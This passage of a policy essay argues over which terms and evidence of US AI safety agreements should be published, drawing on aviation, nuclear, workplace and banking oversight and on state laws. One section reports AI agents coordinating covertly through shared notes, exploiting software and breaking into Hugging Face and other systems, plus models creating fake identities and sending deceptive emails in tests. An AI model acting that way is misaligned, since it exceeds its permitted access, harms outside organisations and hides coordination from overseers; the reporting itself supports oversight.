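Anthropic made the clearest case of any developer for withholding evidence. It told a British parliamentary committee that the passages removed from METR's assessment could speed up other developers. The companies at the August meeting reportedly accepted the framework's secrecy, while developers outside it had reasons to object. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, but that is not a call to publish the centre's results.

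### Security

If a published report explained how to get past an AI model's safeguards, anyone with an account could try the method that day, while the developer might need weeks to repair the model. The same method might also work on other companies' models. Even a test result published without the method may help attackers choose which model to use and which kinds of attack to try.

The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep methods confidential but a weak reason to hide a developer's commitments. A hacker would learn almost nothing from a clause requiring a developer to report serious misuse within three days. Summaries of Anthropic's commitments on Fable 5 are already public, and there is no sign that they have helped an attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute published Mythos Preview's success rate in a simulated network attack, which gave the public a useful measure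 of the danger without explaining how to repeat the attack.

Security therefore justifies a confidential technical annex, and it justifies withholding the parts of the evidence that describe a weakness until developers have fixed it. Occasionally a term is itself sensitive, for example if it requires a company to fix a particular flaw by a certain date. The parties could then publish the deadline and describe the flaw only in the annex.

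### Test integrity

A test is a poor measure of a model if the developer has trained the model on the questions. The model may then give safe answers in the test and dangerous ones elsewhere. Developers can train on the questions by accident, since they use large amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests. A developer that knew the threshold for a review and wanted to avoid one could also try to make its model score just below it.

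But the US arrangement is an odd way to prevent developers from manipulating scores. The Next Web reports that the government shares the classified threshold only with developers, "as appropriate". Officials may have to do this so that companies know which models to submit. As a result, the companies with the most reason to manipulate a score can learn the threshold, while independent researchers, who have no model to submit, cannot. Preventing manipulation is not a good reason to exclude researchers, although officials may have security reasons for doing so.

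Car safety regulators publish much more. According to ABC News, US government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Manufacturers can prepare for these tests, but a car that protects a dummy better usually protects a passenger better too. Training a model on a fixed set of questions may improve only its answers to those questions, so AI testers have a better reason than car testers to keep some of their material secret.

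That reason covers the questions still in use, which belong in a technical annex, but not the subjects tested, the general method or the results. Whether it covers the threshold is less clear. A developer cannot easily aim for a particular score on questions it has never seen, but it might learn to if officials let it repeatedly submit versions of the same model.

### Candour in aviation

Bank supervisors and corporate monitors argue that people will say less if their words may become public. Aviation provides the best-known test of a confidential system.

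The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after a failure to share information. An incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared the information only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. The FAA wanted a third party to do this because people might not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association.

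Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA reports of errors and hazards. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the sender for more detail. NASA removes anything that identifies the sender, destroys the original and puts selected reports in a public database. It also warns organisations that can fix a problem. After a warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

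The FAA cannot use a qualifying report to punish the sender, as NASA (2021) sets out. If the agency learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it;
- has not had an FAA enforcement finding in the previous five years.

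The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, and totalled 2,068,784 by the end of that year. NASA states that it has never exposed a sender's identity. These figures are good evidence that people trust the system, but they do not separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of the waiver, because a pilot who fears losing a licence has a reason to file a report even without much interest in sharing lessons.

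Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, offers a closer comparison. Air traffic controllers filed far more reports after they got their own voluntary programme, and ASRS officials found these reports more candid and detailed. The assessment of candour and detail is the officials' judgement, and the new programme may have changed more than one thing.

ASRS also has limits. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported in an old article that staff fully processed only 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

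The system mainly protects people's identities. Much of what they report becomes public, and the rules that protect them are public too. AI regulators could protect individual employees in the same way. Hiding which company a report concerned would be harder, because only a few developers make the most advanced models and the details of an incident would often reveal the company.

The choice of NASA as an independent third party is also relevant to AI. An engineer who tells the US testing centre about a failed safeguard is telling the department that used export controls against Anthropic. The administration reportedly plans to move the centre's senior officials to the White House, but that would not give developers an independent third party either.

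### Confidential reviews in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry keeps confidential both the contents of its safety reviews and the names of the people who speak to reviewers. Plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO evaluates plants against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. It wrote the reports that the appeals court protected in the *Critical Mass* case.

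INPO's teams include experts from other companies' plants and visit each plant about every two years. Between visits, INPO monitors performance data. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) argues that staff speak frankly because they expect reviewers to use the information privately and constructively. In GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, INPO officials said that a company facing public criticism would become defensive and might do only what the rules required.

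Joseph Rees examined this system in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book based on well over one hundred interviews. According to a summary by the consultancy StoneTurn (2011), INPO grades the plants and announces the best and worst performers at an annual meeting of the industry's top executives. Rees called this "management by embarrassment". If a plant's managers resist, INPO can appeal to their chief executive, and it had managers replaced at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The public did not see the reviews, but the people whose opinion mattered most to a chief executive knew the results.

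Safety improved a great deal. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave to a government commission in 2010. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to typically none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. INPO had also persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they fixed particular safety problems.

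These figures come from INPO and do not show how much of the improvement was due to confidentiality. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, was also inspecting the same plants. Neither body prevented serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, discovered in 2002. StoneTurn notes that the NRC had rated the plant in its top category shortly before the discovery.

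The secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year, so this was a small share, but INPO's warnings were not public. In one case, plant operators learned about problems with a type of pressure relief valve while the public heard nothing about the wider risk. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

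GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections at the time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

Critics later claimed that the NRC's public reports left out too much. Public Citizen, a campaign group, compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants (Energy Daily, *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*). It concluded that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found (Los Angeles Times, *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). The NRC replied that INPO's inspections went further than its own. This is reasonable, because a plant can fall short of excellence without breaking a rule. The Los Angeles Times could not confirm that the leaked INPO documents were authentic.

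Some people within the industry wanted more openness. The Sillin Report, a review that utilities commissioned in 1985, recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. StoneTurn, a consultancy, reports that this was the review's only recommendation that the industry rejected. StoneTurn argues that publishing INPO's conclusions would increase INPO's influence. Nobody has tested that, and it could be wrong if staff became more guarded.

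### Whether AI has the same safeguards

Confidential reviews in nuclear power were one part of a larger system, and several other parts made it harder for a company to use the reviews to conceal a dangerous plant.

| Safeguard | Nuclear power | Advanced AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated inspection | Visits about every two years, with monitoring in between | Officials test some models before release, but no public schedule requires them to inspect the developers |
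| Separate public regulator | The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and can fine their operators | The testing centre cannot license or fine developers, and has stopped publishing its results |
| Shared liability | Operators help pay for one another's accidents | Developers have no comparable arrangement |
| Published accident findings | Operators must report events to the NRC, which makes the reports public | Outsiders rely mostly on developers' own accounts |

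The separate regulator matters most. At the time of GAO's audit, NRC inspectors based at the plants had to read INPO's evaluations and check that operators had reported all significant safety issues. INPO now accepts a duty to ensure that the NRC learns of any violation INPO finds. The NRC's rules are public and apply whatever INPO thinks of a plant, so the confidential reviews add to a legal minimum that anyone can read. The US review framework has no such minimum, so a developer's secret conditions may be the most specific safety requirements the government has placed on that developer.

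Shared liability gave nuclear companies a reason to be strict with each other. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says the Price-Anderson Act in effect made them one another's insurers. The industry's collective insurer also receives INPO's evaluations, and a plant's results affect what it pays for insurance. AI developers have some common interest in preventing serious accidents, since one could lead to tighter rules for all of them. But a smaller failure at one company may send its customers to a rival.

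AI has parts of this system, including METR's reviews of Anthropic, the European Commission's power to inspect models and fine developers, and the US testing centre's evaluations. But the centre's budget is about an eleventh of INPO's, which is roughly $110 million a year and supports around 375 staff.

The need for candour can justify withholding some evidence, particularly interviews and the names of people who report problems, but it does not justify secret terms, because a company reveals nothing to a regulator by signing a promise they both already know. The nuclear industry's arrangements fit this distinction. GAO quoted the agreement between INPO and the NRC in a public audit, and the agreement required the NRC to put minutes of their coordination meetings in its public document room.

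### Commercial harm and speed

AI developers compete much more directly than most nuclear operators did when they founded INPO. A rival could benefit from learning what an unreleased model can do, when it will launch or which customers have early access. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is also partly about safety, because a detailed account of how the company uses AI to speed up its research could help less careful companies build dangerous systems sooner.

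Secrecy can also make it easier to reach an agreement. A company may accept an unusual condition for one model but refuse it if every other regulator will then demand the same. In the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case, an executive assumed that the parties had dropped a promise about prices for a similar reason. Reaching an agreement quickly may matter a great deal if officials believe a model already in use is dangerous.

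Negotiating in private secures most of that speed, even if the two sides publish their agreement afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission's limited delay in publishing no-action letters follows the same principle. Commerce could have negotiated with Anthropic in private and released its letters once Fable 5 was back on the market. A company's fear of setting a precedent is also a poor reason for lasting secrecy, because other developers need to know what officials may ask of them.

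Commercial harm justifies removing customers' names, technical designs and plans for unreleased products, which would mostly be in the evidence. But officials should not simply accept a company's claims about what is sensitive. The Siemens monitor's work plan contained far less business information than Siemens had claimed.

Some terms protect commercial secrets, and publishing those terms would not reveal the secrets. Axios reported that the framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider theft. A smaller developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would want to read those rules first.

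## What outsiders lose when terms are secret

When an agreement is secret, outsiders have to judge the company's compliance mostly by whether they hear of a problem. The less likely a breach is to become public, the less silence should reassure them.

### What silence is worth: an illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies have each made a safety agreement with a regulator, and that 700 keep their promises and 300 do not. An outsider who knows only these totals should put the chance that a given company complies at 70%. The regulator has an 80% chance of detecting each breach but announces only 10% of those it detects.

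Suppose 700 of 1,000 companies comply, and the regulator detects 240 of the 300 breaches but announces only 24. Outsiders then hear nothing about 976 companies, of which 700 comply. If an outsider hears nothing about a company, the chance that it complies is about 0.72, barely higher than the 0.7 they would have assumed anyway.

Now suppose the terms are public. The regulator announces 90% of the breaches it detects, perhaps because people who have read the terms keep asking about them. Journalists, customers and researchers also find and publicise 40% of breaches on their own. Only about 50 breaches stay out of the news, so when outsiders hear of no breach, the chance of compliance rises to 700/750, or 0.93.

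But publication could also make companies less candid with the regulator. If the regulator's chance of detecting a breach fell to 0.3, about 131 breaches would go unreported, and seeing no report of a breach would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of compliance to 0.84.

| | Secret terms | Public terms | Public terms, less candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regulator detects a breach | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
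| Chance that a breach stays out of the news | 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 | (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.168 | (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.438 |
| Chance of compliance, given silence | 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.92) = 0.72 | 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.168) = 0.93 | 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.438) = 0.84 |
| Share of breaches that somebody catches | 80% | 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 88% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% |

Publishing the terms can therefore give outsiders better grounds for confidence while making safety worse. If candour falls as a result, 126 of the 300 breaches go undetected, compared with 60 under secrecy.

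Secrecy catches more breaches than publication only if publication causes a fairly large loss of candour. With these numbers, publication catches more as long as the regulator still detects at least two-thirds of breaches. A bigger loss of candour is more likely if officials publish what companies tell them than if they publish only the terms.

The example also assumes that publicity does not change how many companies break their promises. If publicity cut breaches from 300 to below 143, fewer would go uncaught than under secrecy, even with the loss of candour.

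### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity prevents breaches comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these releases, which described the violations in detail, to local newspapers and trade publications.

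Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cutoff for publicising penalties as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA publicises only the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff outside the agency, so employers could not easily arrange to fall below it. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same industry and area as those just above and just below the cutoff.

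After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Serious accidents also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40. The exact number depends heavily on the method, but either would be a large effect for one press release.

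Employers seem to have feared how others would react to news of their violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Workers probably mattered more than customers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that nearby workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong but not at all where they were weak. Johnson (2022) noted in a presentation that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

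AI developers may be similarly sensitive to publicity, since they compete for a small number of researchers and for large business customers. In the example above, publicity would make up for the loss of candour if it cut breaches by 73%, to 81, but not if it cut them by 30%, to 210. OSHA also finds violations through its own inspections, so it had less to lose from publicity than a regulator that relies on companies to report their own problems.

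Johnson studied the publication of breaches, not of terms. OSHA's rules were already public, so a newspaper could explain what an employer had done wrong. If an agreement's terms are secret, an official who announces a breach has to either reveal at least one term or leave readers unsure what was breached.

### Silicon Valley Bank

US bank supervisors routinely tell banks in confidence what they must fix. This went badly at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The bank closed on March 10, 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, according to *Voluntary Disclosure in the Face of Bank runs*.

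The US Federal Reserve (2023) found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unaddressed warnings about its safety and soundness when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The oldest dated from June 2019. Six had been open since November 2021 and concerned liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when depositors want their money. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 as needing immediate attention.

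The supervisors missed some problems, but their main failure was that they did not get the bank to fix the ones they found. The Federal Reserve's review describes staff who felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In the example above, a breach counts as caught once the regulator detects it, which is too generous if the regulator then does little about it.

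Oversight within the Federal Reserve did not make up for the lack of outside scrutiny. Every year from 2019 to 2022, staff at its board in Washington rated the San Francisco office that supervised SVB "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team responsible for the bank.

Outsiders could not easily have learned of the warnings about SVB. The Sun Journal notes that the Freedom of Information Act specifically exempts bank examination reports, and Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* criticises a legal doctrine that protects such material with criminal penalties. After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published more than two dozen of its confidential documents on the bank.

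These documents are still useful because two reviews disagree about what went wrong, and readers who trust neither can look at the warnings themselves. The 2023 review partly blamed how the Federal Reserve loosened supervision after a 2018 law. A later review by the consulting firm Starling found that the law's requirements were not the cause, and that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022 (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)). Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because the firm appeared connected to the official who led the loosening.

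The usual argument for keeping such warnings secret is that publishing them could start a bank run, which can destroy even a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Fear can also spread. Other small and regional banks lost $220 billion in deposits in the two weeks after SVB failed. Liberty Street Economics (2023), the New York Fed's blog, argues that SVB should have understood how important it was to manage information about its finances. The Federal Reserve's inspector general listed "ineffective public communications" among the causes of the failure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed’s supervision of SVB* (2023).

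If the Federal Reserve had published all 31 of its warnings to SVB in early March 2023, the disclosure might well have caused the run. Publishing each warning soon after it was issued would have been less dangerous, because the bank would have had time to respond. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) similarly argues that the concern about bank runs is weak because early disclosure forces managers to make a bank healthier. But nobody knows whether early disclosure would have saved SVB. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024), which also favours more disclosure, acknowledges that there is little research on its costs and benefits.

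The bank-run argument for secrecy is even weaker for AI. A run weakens a troubled bank, but an unsafe model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it. The closest equivalent is an attacker exploiting a published flaw, which is a reason to delay publishing the details.

### Legislators who cannot read the rules

Regulators' warnings to SVB were secret, but the banking rules behind them were public. In the US framework for reviewing advanced AI models, the rules themselves are secret. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, making the same comparison. Carson argues that people outside the companies need to know how regulators define a violation, and that the secrecy shuts out Congress, independent experts and the public.

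Secrecy also makes it harder for state legislators to write AI laws. In August 2026 California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 813, which would create a commission to designate independent organisations to check AI systems. Certification would be voluntary. Becker (2026) explains in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that legislators needed to decide whether to copy, add to or depart from the federal standards, but could not because none of them was allowed to read the framework. The declaration is one of several statements supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework.

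California was also designing a voluntary system, but in public. An earlier version of the bill linked certification to legal liability. Consumer advocates objected, legislators removed the provision, and the advocates withdrew their opposition. People who see a problem in the federal framework cannot seek a change in the same way unless officials consulted their company.

Becker worries about federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but federal officials have since argued that state laws may still be preempted. State legislators therefore risk conflict with federal policy that they cannot fully see. An unpublished voluntary framework probably could not override a state law by itself, but it could affect what developers are willing to do for a state.

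Becker signed his statement on August 30, when the final votes on the bill were due before the session ended. The government refused two months later. Legislators could have answered most of Becker's questions with a redacted version that included the subjects of the tests but left out the thresholds.

Members of Congress who want to replace the framework have much the same difficulty, unless officials have briefed them privately. Rep. Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system for overseeing advanced AI. Fortune quotes her as arguing that this work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She and her opponents can't easily explain exactly what the bill would change without seeing the current framework.

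### Companies outside the room

Secrecy could make the review system less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies the White House did not brief may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. A voluntary system needs developers to come forward, and officials may know least about those without contacts in Washington.

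Developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit a model for review. Fortune notes that leaving open models out of the framework could help these companies catch up by giving them fewer obstacles, or hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. If the government published the framework, these companies could at least tell customers that a model had not been reviewed because the rules did not cover it.

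The effects reach companies that only use other developers' models. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes AI software for lawyers. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), he recounts losing access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the middle of four large projects when the Commerce Department restricted it in June. He sued but dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions.

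Rothrock must now decide whether to move some of his few engineers onto backup systems in case it happens again. He argues this could be prudent or wasteful, depending on the framework's terms for suspending models. All his other software developers are in Canada, so he also wants to know whether future restrictions might depend on nationality.

Investors face a similar problem. Tom Chavez co-founded super{set}, a firm that creates and funds start-ups, and previously ran data companies under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Chavez (2026) points out that those laws were public, so he could design his companies to comply with them, and other companies could build businesses around helping. If AI developers are not allowed to describe a requirement, nobody can build a product to help them meet it.

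Chavez argues that secret rules favour established companies, because they already know the rules and new companies have no way to find out. This is plausible, but neither he nor Rothrock measures the harm. Both wrote in support of a lawsuit and have a business interest in knowing more. Much of the damage Rothrock describes came from the shutdown itself, and he would have lost Fable 5 even if Commerce had published its reasons.

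Publishing the framework might disappoint them too. Commerce restricted Fable 5 under a different power, so the framework may not mention sudden suspensions. Even then, Rothrock would learn that a successful review offered his suppliers no written protection against them.

### Favouritism that nobody can rule out

Officials who choose which companies get early access to a powerful model can give their friends an advantage. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using regulation to reward some companies and retaliate against others. There is no public evidence that the administration chose trusted partners this way.

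Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a news site that wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders or donors. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Hendrix (2026) says journalists could not find out, though he does not allege that access had favoured either group. Journalists did not know who was on the list or how officials chose them. They could ask participants, but participants had been told to keep the details confidential.

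Secrecy also prevents honest officials from clearing themselves. Rothrock observes that the government restricted Fable 5 but left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, although GPT-5.5 reportedly had the same capability. Officials then restored access to Mythos 5 for some organisations before others. Each decision may have had good security reasons. Rothrock accepts that the records might show officials applying sensible criteria evenly, but an outsider would see the same events if officials had acted arbitrarily.

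A published list of partners would not by itself show whether officials had favored large technology companies, which might dominate the list simply because they run important infrastructure. People would also need the selection criteria and, preferably, some idea of who had applied and been rejected. Even the criteria alone would let a rejected company argue that officials had not followed them.

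### What people learned from the Hugging Face incident

The investigations of OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face show what outsiders can learn when the companies involved publish their evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

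OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Four days later, it asked for help cancelling stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

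On July 27 Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction of the intrusion, covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The reconstruction gives times to the minute and quotes commands word for word, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish its own account.

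OpenAI's researchers gave more detail at a security conference in early August. They traced the incident to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its own records, because it happened inside OpenAI.

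OpenAI also published a technical report, which found that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Any developer that monitors its internal tests less closely than its products can learn from that finding. OpenAI's plans include confining its models more tightly, monitoring their reasoning and centralising its response to incidents. Outsiders can now ask whether it has carried out those plans.

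The companies involved could learn some things without publicity. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection through direct contact, and might have done so even if Hugging Face had announced nothing. OpenAI also worked with JFrog, which makes a software tool that OpenAI's models had exploited. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog then released fixes for eight vulnerabilities. But other AI developers had no part in those conversations and depended on the published accounts to learn how the agents had coordinated.

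By August 6, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Fortune reports that a contractor misconfigured the environment for Meta's test and described Anthropic's incident as the same type of error. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the other companies to check their own tests or made it easier to admit what they found, but the timing alone does not prove either.

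Government testers can also publish such findings. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute acknowledged that it had contributed by giving the models internet access and switching off some of their safeguards. By then, the US testing centre had stopped publishing its reviews.

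The victim wrote one account of the Hugging Face incident and the company responsible wrote the other, so neither is independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the administration to open an independent investigation. Still, the two companies had different interests and records, so readers could compare their accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the public account changed as new evidence came out.

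If a developer described an incident like this one only in a confidential report to the Commerce Department, other developers wouldn't learn from it unless officials recognised the parts relevant to them and passed those on. Neither the public summaries of Anthropic's agreement with the department nor the company's own list of commitments mentions a requirement for officials to do this.

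## Ways to publish terms while protecting sensitive evidence

A government can publish what a developer has promised and still withhold test questions, customer names and unfixed flaws. Some laws already divide safety information this way between the public and the regulator. Private agreements can also give outside reviewers access.

### Laws that split disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It requires the largest developers of advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, including a developer's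 failure to follow its own framework.

The state receives information that the public does not. According to the California Legislature's official summary of the bill, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

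Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which the Seoul commitments did not guarantee.

A company can still satisfy the law with an undemanding framework, because it writes the framework itself. Anthropic has a compliance framework for the law alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, calls the compliance framework weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both documents are public, so Calvin could at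 least compare them.

The law's scope is also limited. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models, and models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Congress could override both states' laws. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would replace significant parts of state law.

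The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce that risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

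Article 78 of the Act requires officials and the outside experts working for them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules may make developers more willing to share evidence, but they do not entitle the public to learn what officials concluded from it.

| Law | The public | Outside reviewers | The regulator |
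|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Safety frameworks and release reports, with explained redactions | No right of access | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | No right of access | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Access if the developer or the Commission appoints them, under confidentiality rules | Frameworks, model reports and, on request, access to the model |

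### Trade secrets and a public-interest override

The permission to redact trade secrets could leave readers with very little information. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois two weeks before SB 53 became law. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and the secrecy has commercial value. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability might qualify.

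Some valid redactions would defeat the purpose of publication. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which a rival could copy after learning its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test worked. A company could also stretch the definition of a trade secret to hide something merely embarrassing. Trade secret claims often go untested until somebody disputes them in court, and none of the four bills set out a clear procedure for doing that. California's was the only one that did not let the attorney general request an unredacted copy.

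Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could still redact the same passage for another reason, such as national security. It would send its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general, who could challenge a claim after giving the developer a chance to respond or to suggest another way to inform the public. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government challenge such claims and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

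The override would not force a company to write anything down, so a developer worried about disclosure could describe its tests too vaguely to need redaction. Hattingh treats the developer's freedom to decide what goes into the document as a way to keep the burden low, but it is also the easiest way to avoid the rule. A regulator would need to require minimum contents too, such as a description of each test detailed enough for another expert to criticise it.

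The timing of an override also matters, because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish pesticide data. It held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy could require compensation, but that the law was constitutional for data submitted later without such a promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though no one had explicitly promised to keep them secret.

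Hattingh therefore wants states to set the rule before developers come to expect secrecy. The argument applies even more directly to negotiated agreements. If US officials promise developers confidentiality during a model review, Congress may find it expensive to open those records later. Officials could avoid this by specifying in each agreement, before the developer hands anything over, which information they will publish and when.

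### Reviewers with private access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes showing outside evaluators the safety evidence that the company will not make public and letting them publish their conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, Anthropic decides what to share and must approve publication. At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in agreed categories, but they can tell readers whether they think the removal was justified. The third adds access much like an employee's. METR received it in October 2026, when six of its staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally,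 the internal design of the models.

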